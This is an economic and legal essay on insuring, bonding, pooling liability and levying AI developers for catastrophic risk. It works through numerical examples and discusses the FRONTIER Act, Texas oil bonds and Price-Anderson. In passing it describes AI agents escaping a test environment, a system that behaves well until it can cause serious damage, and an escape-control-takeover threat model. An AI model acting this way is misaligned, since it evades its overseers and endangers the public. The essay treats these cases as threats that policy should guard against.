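Weil supports his case with the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods. Fire insurers backed it in 1894, when electricity was new and they had to pay if an insured building burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests themselves, but he thinks this works because their customers want products that will not hurt them. AI customers have less reason to insist on safety when the likely victims are strangers.

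Under his plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but it would not have to judge the safety of any model. Insurers could hire the same experts as the verification organisations. They would write one-year policies and reassess a developer when it began a major training run or released a model for anyone to download.

The FRONTIER Act is the bill closest to becoming a national system of verification. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan listed no further action as of September 9.

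The bill would make large developers publish their plans for managing risk and undergo annual audits. According to BillTrack50's summary, "very large" developers would also face continuing assessment by licensed verification organisations. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, reports that these organisations would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules might answer part of Weil's criticism, but a verifier could still lose a customer by being strict. Weil says adding compulsory insurance would take only an amendment.

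California's SB 813 would have offered developers protection from lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state's attorney general had approved. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed that session, but he expects similar proposals to return. Connecticut has passed a more limited law, which sets up a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations. Their approval would help a developer in court but not protect it completely.

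A developer would choose and pay its insurer too, so insurers have an advantage only if they lose money when they are wrong. An insurer with many similar customers would soon notice if it was charging too little for the $1 billion incident, which happens about once in 50 years, but it might take 1,000 years to notice the same mistake for the catastrophe. Weil admits that premiums will not reflect such extreme risks, because the insurer could not pay and so would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and leave the most extreme risks to public oversight and other remedies.

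Weil also expects insurers to charge more for systems they find hard to assess, which would act as a "tax on opacity and misalignment". This could be a powerful incentive. If the large developer had to buy $20 billion of cover at 10% of the limit, it would pay $2 billion a year, 50 times the $40 million the insurer could expect to pay in claims. If the insurer halved the price in return for the safeguard, the developer would save $1 billion on its premium and $250 million on its own expected losses, so it would adopt the safeguard.

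But nearly all of this incentive comes from overcharging. Weil also wants insurers to compete to price the risk accurately. If they did, the premium would fall towards $40 million and the discount for the safeguard would shrink to $20 million.

### Do the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm?

Weil argues that compulsory insurance would help against uninsurable catastrophes even if insurers left that risk out of the premium, because they would still demand better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents. He thinks these are largely the same precautions that would prevent a catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face partly supports him, because the agents escaped from a test environment, and an escape could also be the first step towards something much worse.

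The safeguard in the $10 trillion case fits Weil's description because it halves the chance of both the incident and the catastrophe. The small developer still refuses it under a $20 billion mandate, since it costs $1 billion and saves only $20 million a year. Weil's argument therefore holds only if precautions that work against both dangers are also cheap enough to be worth buying for the reduction in insured losses alone.

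A mandate may lead a small developer to buy some precautions it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a different precaution halved both risks for $15 million a year. Without a mandate, it would save the small developer only $11 million, so the developer would refuse it. With a mandate, the developer would buy it, which would prevent about $5 billion of expected harm a year for very little money. The large developer would buy this precaution in any case.

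Other precautions may work against only one of the dangers. The next table compares three precautions for the small developer, assuming that it has $20 billion in assets and insurance and that the insurer can see what it does:

| Precaution | Yearly saving for the developer | Yearly saving for society |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of both the incident and the catastrophe | $20 million | $5.01 billion |
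| Cuts the chance of the incident by 90%, with no effect on the catastrophe | $18 million | $18 million |
| Halves the chance of the catastrophe only | $10 million | $5 billion |

The developer gains almost twice as much from preventing incidents alone as from halving the chance of a catastrophe. If it could afford only one of the two, it would prevent incidents, even though halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth far more to society.

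Weil's earlier work gives a reason to expect such cases. A system that behaved well until it could do serious damage would cause few insurance claims before then. Ordinary premiums also include no adjustment like the elasticities in his formula for punitive damages.

Weil is more convincing when he says that any approach to extreme risks would need the kind of evaluations that insurers would pay for. A tax authority setting a levy, for example, could use an insurer's records of how well a developer contained its systems during tests. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $20 billion loses the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one, so it has little reason to find out which of the two a system is more likely to cause.

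## Bonds, minimum assets and pooled liability

Insurance increases the money available to compensate victims, but AI developers can buy little of it, so the state may need other ways to secure that money. The state could allow only firms with enough assets to operate, require each firm to deposit money in advance as a bond, or make competitors pay any damages that a firm cannot.

### Keeping poorer firms out

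Under a minimum asset rule, a firm may not take up a dangerous activity unless it has at least a set amount of assets. Shavell finds that this keeps out the firms that would take the least care and have the least reason to ask whether the activity is worth its risk. The rule does not change how careful the remaining firms are, because they have the same amount to lose as before.

In the $100 billion case, the developer worth $16 billion spends $300 million on care, and each release costs society $2.8 billion in care and expected harm. A $100 billion minimum asset requirement would stop this developer from releasing anything. Society would gain if that stopped a release that earns $1.5 billion, but would lose $1.2 billion if it stopped one that earns $4 billion, because that release is worth making even without proper precautions.

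Shavell therefore concludes that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. A developer worth $81 billion would spend $800 million on care, close to the ideal $900 million. Its release would cost society $1.91 billion, of which the developer would expect to pay $1.7 billion. Some of its releases would cost society more than they earned, but only by up to about $210 million. If a $100 billion minimum kept this developer out, society would lose a net benefit of about $3 billion from any release that would have earned $5 billion.

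In Shavell's model, some minimum asset requirement is worth having if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. In this case, that condition holds if the average release earns less than $10 billion.

In the $10 trillion case, a $20 billion minimum for assets would exclude the small developer. Without that minimum, the small developer would run any system that earned it more than $22 million a year, at an expected cost to society of about $10 billion. The large developer would still run its system without the safeguard, and a minimum high enough to change that would have excluded even Anthropic at its offering price.

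Shavell thinks a minimum asset rule can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot see a firm's precautions, because a firm that pays no premium has more of its own money to lose. The rule may also lead owners to put more money into a firm, which would then have more reason to be careful. However, a firm could show the state enough money at an inspection and pay it out to shareholders the next day. A bond prevents this by giving the money, or a promise of it, to somebody else.

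### Who holds a bond

A firm can post a cash bond by depositing money with a regulator, which returns it once the firm has finished the work safely. For mines on federal land, the Bureau of Land Management keeps the cash in a US Treasury account (Code of Federal Regulations, *What forms of individual financial guarantee are acceptable to BLM?*).

Most firms would rather buy a surety bond. An insurer, called the surety, promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the firm fails to meet its obligations. If the surety pays, it tries to recover the money from the firm. A liability insurer normally can't recover what it pays from its customer, so a surety bond leaves the firm with more reason to take care than liability insurance does. A bank can make a similar promise through a letter of credit.

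Depending on the bond's terms, a firm might forfeit the money for causing harm, breaking a safety rule or leaving without cleaning up. An AI developer that ran a model only on its own computers could perhaps recover its bond after deleting the model and waiting for any late claims. If anyone can download the model, there is no similar point at which to return the bond, because the developer cannot delete other people's copies.

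### The Texas oil experiment

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with cement to keep pollution out of groundwater. If the operator goes out of business first, it leaves an "orphan" well for the state to plug. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied what happened when Texas required all its oil and gas producers to post bonds.

The industry had thousands of small firms. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that the smallest producers together pumped a fifth of the state's output but left nearly all the orphan wells and committed 95% of the rule violations. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed, most often because the firm had gone out of business with no assets.

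Texas introduced bonds in 1991, but producers with a good record could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. The legislature removed that option in June 2001. Producers then had to post either $2 for every foot of well depth or a fixed sum for all their wells: $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

Almost all of them bought a surety bond or letter of credit. A safe firm typically paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, while a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay more than 10% to 15%. For five wells of average depth, the safe firm might pay $330 a year and the risky one $2,475. The risky firm might also have to put up collateral.

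Boomhower combined the state regulator's records of licences, monthly output, orphan wells, rule violations and blowouts (accidents in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well). Each firm had to comply with the rule when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal date depended on when the firm had first registered, so it was close to random. He could therefore compare firms that renewed just before the rule began with firms that renewed just after. For production, he compared firms that already had a bond in a given month with firms that did not yet need one.

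The rule pushed an extra 5% to 7% of firms out of the industry, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Among long-established producers, 28.3% of the smallest fifth left during the year of the rollout, compared with 16.5% the year before. In the largest fifth, the share rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5% once they had a bond. Many wells passed to other operators instead of closing, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

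The environmental changes were bigger. Firms leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before they had to post bonds, and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by 22% to 24%, and blowouts by about 69%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell noticeably at small drillers but not at large ones.

Boomhower is less certain that the bonds caused these environmental changes. Such incidents are rare, so he had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and something else might have changed in the meantime. He found no other new Texas rule that seemed likely to explain the improvement, and a comparison with neighbouring Louisiana still showed blowouts falling by 51%.

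Bonds seem to have improved the industry partly by removing its worst firms. In the 2015 version, firms that left had 42% more violations per well than firms that stayed. But blowouts also fell by 62% among the firms that stayed, which suggests many of them became more careful.

The rule did not end the problem of orphan wells. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that bonds for individual wells were still $2 a foot in 2024, when the state estimated average plugging costs at about $16 a foot. Owners can also sell old wells to firms that may never plug them. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of wells in Texas and three other states, by Boomhower and two colleagues. Five years after being sold, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than idle wells that had not been sold,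 and small firms were especially unlikely to plug theirs.

### What carries over to AI

Texas had thousands of producers and enough accidents for sureties to tell good risks from bad ones. A surety for AI developers would have a handful of customers and no past catastrophes to learn from. It might still recognise that a start-up with little money and poor security is a bad risk, but it would have as much trouble as a liability insurer in ranking the leading developers by risk.

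A bond's effect also depends on the size of the firm. The largest oil producers hardly responded to the bond, presumably because they could already pay for their wells. The leading AI developers could likewise pay for a $1 billion accident. In a $10 trillion catastrophe, they would be more like the small producers, unable to pay in full, but the state would need to require a bond far larger than any surety could sell.

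Another difference is that every well eventually needs plugging, whereas the large developer has only a 0.1% annual chance of causing the catastrophe. An operator that walks away from a well is almost certain to lose its bond, so even a small bond can change its decision. The Texas results therefore apply best to duties that an AI developer will certainly have to perform, such as keeping a security team while its model is running or deleting dangerous models before it closes.

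### A $20 billion bond

Suppose the large developer in the $10 trillion case has to post a $20 billion cash bond, which it loses if its system causes a catastrophe. If it could have earned 3% a year more by investing the money in its business, the bond costs it $600 million a year, whether or not it uses the safeguard.

The $20 billion was already part of the $500 billion that victims could collect, so the bond does not give the developer more to lose, and the developer still refuses the safeguard. But the bond discourages the developer from running a system that earns very little, because running one without the safeguard now costs $1.12 billion a year instead of $520 million.

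The small developer would have to raise at least $18 billion from investors or a surety. If investors provided the money, the safeguard would save the developer $20 million a year, the same as under a $20 billion insurance mandate with an insurer that can see the safeguard.

The bond can do much more if the developer also loses it for a breach that an inspector can observe. Suppose an auditor tests every year whether the system can escape from its test environment. A developer without the safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, and one with it has a 2% chance. If failure costs the whole bond, the safeguard saves the large developer another $1.6 billion a year on average:

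| Large developer, each year | Bond lost only after a catastrophe | Bond also lost after a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying cost of the bond | $600 million | $600 million |
| Saving from the safeguard | $260 million | $1.86 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The developer now buys the safeguard, and would do so as long as the safeguard reduced its chance of failing the audit by at least 3.7 percentage points. If a developer that failed forfeited only $1 billion of the bond, the reduction would have to be 74 percentage points, and few audits are accurate enough to produce a difference that large. A large forfeiture can therefore make up for a less accurate audit, but it also punishes careful developers that fail by bad luck. The developer in this example still has a 2% chance of failing when it uses the safeguard, so it expects to lose $400 million a year.

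Losing the bond after an audit also helps with harms that leave nobody to sue, because the state collects before the catastrophe.

For the large developer, a $20 billion fine would have the same effect as losing the bond, without the carrying cost. The bond has an advantage when a firm might run out of money before the regulator tries to collect. How well either penalty works depends on what the audit measures. If the developer could pass with a $100 million change that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, it would probably make that change instead of buying the safeguard.

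### Why bonds are hard to run

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) compared environmental bonds with bonds that workers might post and lose if they shirked. Economists had found three main difficulties with the workers' bonds: moral hazard, a lack of ready money and legal restrictions.

A firm that buys a guarantee instead of depositing cash may still have to set aside a lot of money. Banks have reportedly asked mining companies for collateral worth 120% to 200% of a letter of credit, according to FindLaw's *Mining and the Vanishing Surety Bond Market*. On those terms, a $20 billion guarantee would require $24 billion to $40 billion of collateral, which the company may be unable to use for the life of the project.

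Regulators can avoid this problem by keeping bonds small, but small bonds may not cover the harm. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that oil and gas bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to pay for plugging an average orphan well.

Moral hazard can affect the holder of a bond as well as the firm that posts it. A government that keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to find breaches, particularly if it is short of money or dislikes the developer. It could instead pay forfeited bonds into an independent fund and let an outside arbitrator decide whether a breach occurred. A regulator might also make the opposite mistake and excuse a serious breach because taking the bond would bankrupt an important company.

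A developer with $20 billion at stake would dispute almost any failed audit. Precise conditions would leave less to dispute, but they would not cover dangers that their drafters did not foresee.

A court might refuse to enforce such a large forfeiture when no harm had occurred. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man failed to declare $357,144 in cash he was taking out of the country. The Supreme Court ruled that confiscating all of it would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine. A bond might survive because the developer had accepted its terms in advance, but the state would need to explain why a failed audit justified losing $20 billion.

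### Making competitors pay the rest

One developer cannot pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, but several together could pay more of it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a leading developer causes a catastrophe and runs out of money, all the other leading developers pay the remaining damages.

Friedman bases his proposal on state insurance guaranty associations. When an insurer fails, its customers can claim from the association, usually up to a limit. The association raises the money from the surviving insurers, generally in proportion to the premiums they collect. Friedman would instead charge riskier developers more, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits, charges riskier banks more.

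Suppose there are five developers like the large one, each worth $500 billion and each with its own 0.1% annual chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe. Together they could pay $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the harm. The developer at fault still loses $500 billion, exactly as before, so its own saving from the safeguard is still $260 million a year. But its four competitors would also save money if it used the safeguard:

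| One developer's safeguard | Saving each year |
|---|---|
| That developer | $260 million |
| Its four competitors together | $1 billion |
| Victims who would otherwise go unpaid | $3.75 billion |
| Total | $5.01 billion |

Each developer's safeguard costs $1 billion and saves the five developers $1.26 billion between them. None would buy one alone, but if all five agreed to buy one, each would be $260 million a year better off. With only three developers, each safeguard would save the group $760 million, and the agreement would no longer be worthwhile.

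A developer that secretly broke the agreement would save $740 million a year, so the others would need to check for violations. Friedman expects competitors to do this well because they understand the technology better than a regulator does. He suggests they agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling AI systems, and perhaps set up a mutual insurer like those owned by large American law firms. But developers have good commercial reasons to hide their methods from one another.

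### Charging riskier developers more

Friedman's other incentive is that a safer developer would pay a smaller share when a competitor caused a catastrophe. This could work if the harm were small enough for the group to cover. Suppose the catastrophe cost $2.25 trillion instead of $10 trillion. After the developer at fault paid $500 billion, the other four would owe $437.5 billion each. If one of them used the safeguard and so counted as half as risky, it would owe $250 billion and the other three would owe $500 billion each.

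The four competitors together have a 0.4% annual chance of causing the catastrophe, so the smaller share saves the safer developer $750 million a year. Combined with its own $260 million saving, this is just enough to justify buying the safeguard. But the incentive shrinks as others buy it too. If the other four already used it, the fifth would save only about $385 million.

If the harm is $10 trillion, risk-based shares add no incentive to use the safeguard. The safer developer would owe a seventh of the remaining $9.5 trillion, or about $1.36 trillion, which is still far more than it has, so it would lose everything with or without the safeguard. The state could keep the incentive by collecting risk-based dues every year, but the dues would then work much like a levy.

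Whoever sets the shares would also have to take the safeguard into account. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman suggests estimating risk from inputs such as computing power and revenue from AI. Adopting the safeguard would change neither, so it would not reduce the developer's share, just as it would not reduce a levy based on size.

### When to involve the competitors

Friedman warns that developers may become less careful if competitors share their costs. His simplest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which competitors pay nothing until the developer at fault has run out of money.

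Friedman worries, though, that bankrupting a developer might interrupt valuable safety work or let a more reckless company buy its technology, so he also considers starting the shared payments earlier. If competitors took over after the first $100 billion and the developer at fault owed nothing more, the safeguard would save that developer only $60 million a year. He suggests treating the competitors' payments as loans to the developer, which would restore some of its incentive to adopt the safeguard.

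Sharing liability also gives developers more reason to move assets out of claimants' reach. If one of the five borrowed $300 billion and paid it to shareholders, it would have that much less to lose in a catastrophe caused by any of the five. This would reduce its expected liability by $1.5 billion a year, compared with $300 million if it were liable only for its own system.

If the small developer joined the group and caused the catastrophe, it would pay $2 billion and its five large competitors would pay up to $2.5 trillion. That would give them a reason to inspect it closely, but also an excuse to keep it out of the market. Friedman wants Congress to exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, which normally restricts cooperation between competitors. Developers could misuse a broad exemption to delay products, raise prices or set standards that only large companies could meet.

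Competitors might also cooperate to avoid liability. If a court held one developer responsible for the $10 trillion catastrophe, the other four would lose a combined $2 trillion, so they would have a strong reason to help it win the case, and perhaps to withhold what they found when they inspected it.

The group may also be much poorer after a catastrophe. If customers and governments turned against AI and each of the five companies lost 80% of its value, together they could pay only $500 billion, 5% of the harm. Several developers could cause the same disaster if they all relied on the same faulty software. The shared safety tools that Friedman hopes for would make this more likely if the tools were flawed.

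### The Price-Anderson Act

The American nuclear industry already pools liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, operators buy private insurance and share accident costs above the insurance limit.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The operator's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | All operators of large reactors | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
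| Anything more | Congress decides | No guaranteed amount |

Operators pay for the second layer through retrospective charges, due only after an accident. They can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Annual payments are capped at about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount could take seven years. Operators avoid the carrying cost of a bond, but victims depend on them still being able to pay several years after the accident.

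The industry has never had to pay these charges. The Three Mile Island accident cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the first layer.

Friedman would normally take everything the firm at fault has before asking its competitors to pay, whereas Price-Anderson charges all operators the same retrospective amount for each large reactor, regardless of who caused the accident or how safe the reactor is. The Act also caps liability at the total of the two layers, so an operator at fault can keep its other assets even if victims have not been fully compensated. Congress promises to consider further compensation but does not say how much.

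Before the industry shared these costs, the government covered them. In 1957 insurers would provide only $60 million of cover, so the government added an indemnity of $500 million. It charged operators $30 a year for every 1,000 kilowatts of a reactor's thermal power, or $90,000 a year for a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. These were the power-based fees that Trout criticised. In 1975 Congress decided to replace the indemnity with retrospective charges, and the indemnity ended for large commercial reactors in 1982.

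The nuclear scheme can spread a bill across about 95 reactors, while a scheme for leading AI developers might have five members. To raise $16 billion, each would have to pay $3.2 billion. The large developers could easily afford that, but $16 billion would cover only 0.16% of the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

Copying the cap would also weaken developers' existing incentive to prevent a catastrophe. If the five developers split a maximum bill of $20 billion equally, the one at fault would pay $4 billion in damages instead of $500 billion. Halving the chance of a catastrophe with the safeguard would then save that developer $2 million a year in expected damages instead of $250 million. Lawmakers who want AI developers to share liability would do better to leave out the cap.

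## What a regulator must know to use each remedy

Before choosing among these remedies, a legislature has to ask who would run each one and what information they would have. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell compared liability, which works after a harm, with safety regulation, which works before one. He argued that the choice should depend on whether the state or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. He thought governments had broadly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly restricting many activities that endanger health or the environment.

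### The four considerations applied to AI

Two facts count against using liability for a $10 trillion catastrophe. No developer could pay, and perhaps nobody would be left to sue. The developer's knowledge counts in favour of liability, because its staff have worked with the system and the state's officials have not. But the state may know some things that developers don't. In part of Shavell's 1983 model, each firm knows its own circumstances, while only the regulator knows about a danger common to all of them. For example, an agency that collected incident reports from every developer might be the first to notice the same fault in all their systems.

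Shavell notes that victims often know better than the state who is harming them and how badly, but not when the harm is invisible, as with an odourless carcinogen. Hugging Face found the intruder in its own systems, but a person whose data an AI agent had copied might never find out.

Liability usually costs less to run than regulation because courts act only after an accident, but random checks can make regulation cheaper. Suppose the large developer in the $10 trillion case falsely claims to use the $1 billion safeguard, which cuts its levy by $4.75 billion a year. Skipping the safeguard saves it $1 billion but adds $260 million to its expected damages, so it gains $740 million before any checks. If the tax authority checked one year in four and collected only the missing levy for that year, the developer would expect to owe about $1.19 billion, which is more than it would gain by cheating.

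### Who estimates what

The table compares the remedies with ordinary strict liability and with a detailed safety rule.

| Remedy | What somebody has to estimate | Who, and when | If the charge or requirement is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Harm that occurred | Court, after the harm | Too little care | Too much care |
| Levy | Probability and size of the catastrophe, effect of precautions, payable value | Tax authority, before any harm | Developers skip worthwhile precautions | Developers shut down useful systems |
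| Near-miss damages | The same, plus expected harm from smaller incidents | Jury, after an incident | Developers skip worthwhile precautions | The award bankrupts the developer |
| Compulsory insurance | Amount of cover; probability and effect of precautions | Regulator sets the amount, insurers estimate the rest, before any harm | Most of a catastrophe stays uncovered | No solvent insurer can sell the policy |
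| Bond lost after a failed audit | Size of the bond, accuracy of the audit | Regulator, before any harm | Failing costs less than the precaution | Careful developers lose fortunes by bad luck |
| Pooled liability | Each developer's share of the risk | Whoever sets the shares, before any harm | Risky developers pay too little for competitors' accidents | Safe developers pay too much |
| Detailed safety rule | Probability and size of the catastrophe, effect and cost of precautions | Regulator, before any harm | The rule leaves out worthwhile precautions | The rule requires wasteful ones |

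Compulsory insurance seems to require the least knowledge from the state, but it removes the need to estimate probabilities only when insurers can cover the harm. In his interview with Filan, Weil suggested that a regulator licensing AI models could require cover equal to the worst harm it thought a system could do. The developer could then release the system if an insurer offered it an affordable policy. The regulator would have to estimate the size of the harm but not its probability. Insurers could not cover a $10 trillion harm, though, so the requirement would amount to a ban, however unlikely the catastrophe was.

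### How wrong can the levy be?

A tax authority does not need an exact probability to make the large developer buy the safeguard. The true annual chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but the levy depends on what the authority believes:

| Authority's estimate | Levy without the safeguard | Developer's saving from the safeguard | Developer's cheapest way to run the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $950 million | $735 million | $1.47 billion, without the safeguard |
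| 0.016% | $1.52 billion | $1.02 billion | $2.02 billion, with it |
| 0.1% | $9.5 billion | $5.01 billion | $6.01 billion, with it |
| 1% | $95 billion | $47.76 billion | $48.76 billion, with it |

The developer buys the safeguard if the authority's estimate is about 0.016% or more, so the levy produces the right precaution even if the estimate is six times too low. But an estimate of 0.016% leads to too many risky systems, because the developer will run any system that brings in more than $2.02 billion a year, although running it costs society $6.01 billion.

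This sixfold margin exists because the safeguard is cheap. If it cost $4 billion a year, it would still be worth buying for society, but the developer would refuse it once the authority's estimate fell below about 0.079%, which is too low by little more than a fifth.

A tenfold overestimate leads the developer to close any system that earns less than about $48.8 billion a year, including many that society would be better off keeping. If the developer keeps the system open, it spends too much on safety. Suppose a further precaution costs $20 billion a year and halves the risk that remains after the safeguard. It prevents about $2.5 billion of expected harm but cuts the levy by $23.75 billion, so the developer buys it and wastes about $17.5 billion.

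The authority can also misjudge how much harm a catastrophe would cause. If it has the probability right, the developer buys the safeguard as long as the authority expects at least $1.98 trillion of harm, about a fifth of the true figure. But errors in the two estimates multiply. If the authority's estimates of the probability and the harm are both a third of the true values, the safeguard saves the developer only about $730 million, and the developer doesn't buy it. It would still buy the safeguard if only one estimate were that low.

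The authority can be less exact about how well the safeguard works. It should halve the levy for a developer that uses the safeguard, but a discount of 8% would be enough to persuade the developer to use it. Overrating a precaution is more dangerous than underrating one. If the authority wrongly gave the same 50% discount for a useless measure costing $100 million, the developer would buy that measure instead of the safeguard.

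Payable value is hard to measure, but it matters least in this case. Anthropic's levy for the same risk would be $8.5 billion a year if it could pay $1.5 trillion, but should be $9.7 billion if the accident would cut its value to $300 billion.

### What a jury learns from an incident

Near-miss damages, like the levy, still work if the chance of catastrophe is underestimated at 0.016%. A jury using that figure would award about $76 billion in punitive damages for a $1 billion incident, and the developer would still buy the safeguard. A tenfold overestimate does less harm than under a levy, because the developer cannot pay more than it has. The jury would award $4.75 trillion, but the developer would pay $499 billion. Its expected punitive damages would be about $10 billion a year, close to the correct $9.5 billion, whereas the mistaken levy would be $95 billion.

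Unlike a tax authority, a jury also has to estimate how likely the smaller incident was. Suppose the jury puts the annual chance at 20% instead of 2%. It then divides the cost of the catastrophe among ten times as many expected incidents and awards only $47.5 billion. The safeguard would save the developer $735 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer would refuse it.

Weil argues that every policy against AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury has the advantage of making its estimate after seeing a system fail. To see how much an incident can reveal, suppose experts think a system is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Each year, a sound system has a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion incident and a 0.001% chance of the catastrophe, while a faulty one has chances of 5% and 0.2%. Before any incident, the average chance of catastrophe is about 0.1%.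 An incident is ten times as likely in a faulty system, so after one occurs, the chance that the system is faulty rises to 91% and the estimated chance of catastrophe to about 0.18%.

A tax authority could learn from the same incident and raise the levy at its next assessment, so waiting for a lawsuit has less advantage than Weil suggests. A jury can use the new evidence to charge a developer for risks it took in earlier years. An annual levy normally cannot do this, but it applies to developers whose systems have not yet failed.

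More precise estimates are not always worth their cost. Shavell points out that measuring harm accurately in court improves behaviour mainly when injurers could have predicted that harm while deciding how careful to be. Drivers know little about how badly they might injure a stranger, so a table of average damages would give them much the same incentive as a detailed trial. If developers cannot tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.2% risk at release, courts could save money by treating the two risks alike. The parties would still have strong reason to argue about the difference, since each will spend up to a dollar to move the award by a dollar.

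### Tests and incident reports

Developers and governments can test a system before it causes harm, but tests alone cannot easily measure a very small probability. If an event never happens in n independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its probability is below roughly 3/n. To show with that confidence that the annual chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 tests without a catastrophe, each reproducing a whole year of real use.

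Evaluators can instead break the route to a catastrophe into steps. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of escaping from its computers in a given year, a 10% chance of then gaining control of something important, and a 20% chance of not being stopped in time. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe that year. Tests might measure the chance of escape fairly well, but the later steps depend on how the outside world reacts. If the estimates for those two steps were each a third of the true value, the result would be a ninth of the true value, and a levy based on it would be too low.

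Incident reports show what happens in real use, but large incidents are rare. Each system like the large developer's has a $1 billion incident about once in 50 years. If ten developers each ran one such system for ten years, they would have two of these incidents on average, with a 13% chance of having none. A decade without a large incident would be weak evidence that the systems were safe. Reports of smaller failures would come in faster, but somebody would have to judge how closely those failures were related to a catastrophe.

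### Asking experts

Trout would fill this gap with the regular survey of experts and developers that would set the fees in his indemnity scheme. Developers could report how dangerous they think their systems are without revealing the technical secrets behind that opinion. A developer would have to take part in the latest survey before training a new advanced model.

The state would want to pay experts for good answers, but it may never find out which answers were right. Trout's solution is a scoring method known as the Bayesian Truth Serum, from Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Each expert chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The expert's score is

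ln(aₖ/gₖ) + w × Σ aⱼ ln(yⱼ/aⱼ).

In the first term, aₖ is the share of experts who chose the same answer as this expert, and gₖ is the geometric mean of the shares the group predicted for that answer. The term is positive when the answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions. In it, yⱼ is the share this expert predicted for answer j, and w sets the term's weight. The term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

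Suppose the survey question is whether a system's annual chance of catastrophe is above or below 0.05%. The group predicts that 20% will answer "above", but 30% do. Each expert who answered "above" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, for that answer. The other 70% each score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, because their answer was less common than the group predicted. An expert who predicted the split exactly loses nothing on the second term, while one who predicted 5% "above" and 95% "below" loses about 0.32 if w is 1.

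The method encourages honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. An expert who privately believes the risk is above 0.05% might expect 40% of the group to agree, and expect those who disagree to predict only 15%. The expert would then expect the group to predict about 22%, so answering "above" honestly should score about 0.59, while answering "below" should score about −0.21. Prelec shows that honesty gives the best expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority.

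That result requires a large group whose members start from similar background beliefs and each expect most of the others to be honest. An AI survey might not meet these conditions. The method also never compares the answers with what actually happens. If every expert sincerely underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, all of them can score well while the levy is a tenth of what it should be.

Developers also have a lot to gain from lying. Suppose the authority sets the large developer's levy by averaging 200 estimates, and every honest expert says 0.1%. A developer that says zero lowers the average, and therefore its levy, by 0.5%. This saves it $47.5 million a year, so its reward for honesty would have to be worth more than that. Trout suggests either very large rewards or leaving a developer's own estimate out of its own fee, so that it gains nothing by lying alone. But if five developers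 all agreed to say zero, each one's levy would still fall by about $190 million because of the other four's estimates.

Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion and reward whistleblowers. He also expects developers to betray agreements to collude, because a high estimate raises their competitors' fees. This incentive might break up a conspiracy to understate the risk, but it also gives each developer a reason to exaggerate it. He would ban participants from polling experts just before the official survey, since people who had seen the results could predict the others' answers without relying on their own knowledge. He cites a 2013 study by Ray Weaver and Dražen Prelec as consistent with the theory and says the method needs more tests.

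Even honest estimates of the risk might differ too much to be useful. In the $10 trillion case, the one-in-a-million risk from Weil's example would produce a levy of $9.5 million a year, while the 10% that Filan mentioned for AI development as a whole would produce $950 billion a year. Safety tests may not narrow the gap much, because two experts can accept the same results and still disagree about what would happen after a system escaped.

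### Would a safety rule need less information?

Weil told Filan that liability requires less knowledge than detailed rules do, because a regulator writing rules has to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. This is clearly true of ordinary strict liability, but less clearly true of the remedies aimed at catastrophes. Near-miss damages and levies both require an estimate of the danger, and an authority that lowers a levy for good precautions also has to know which precautions work.

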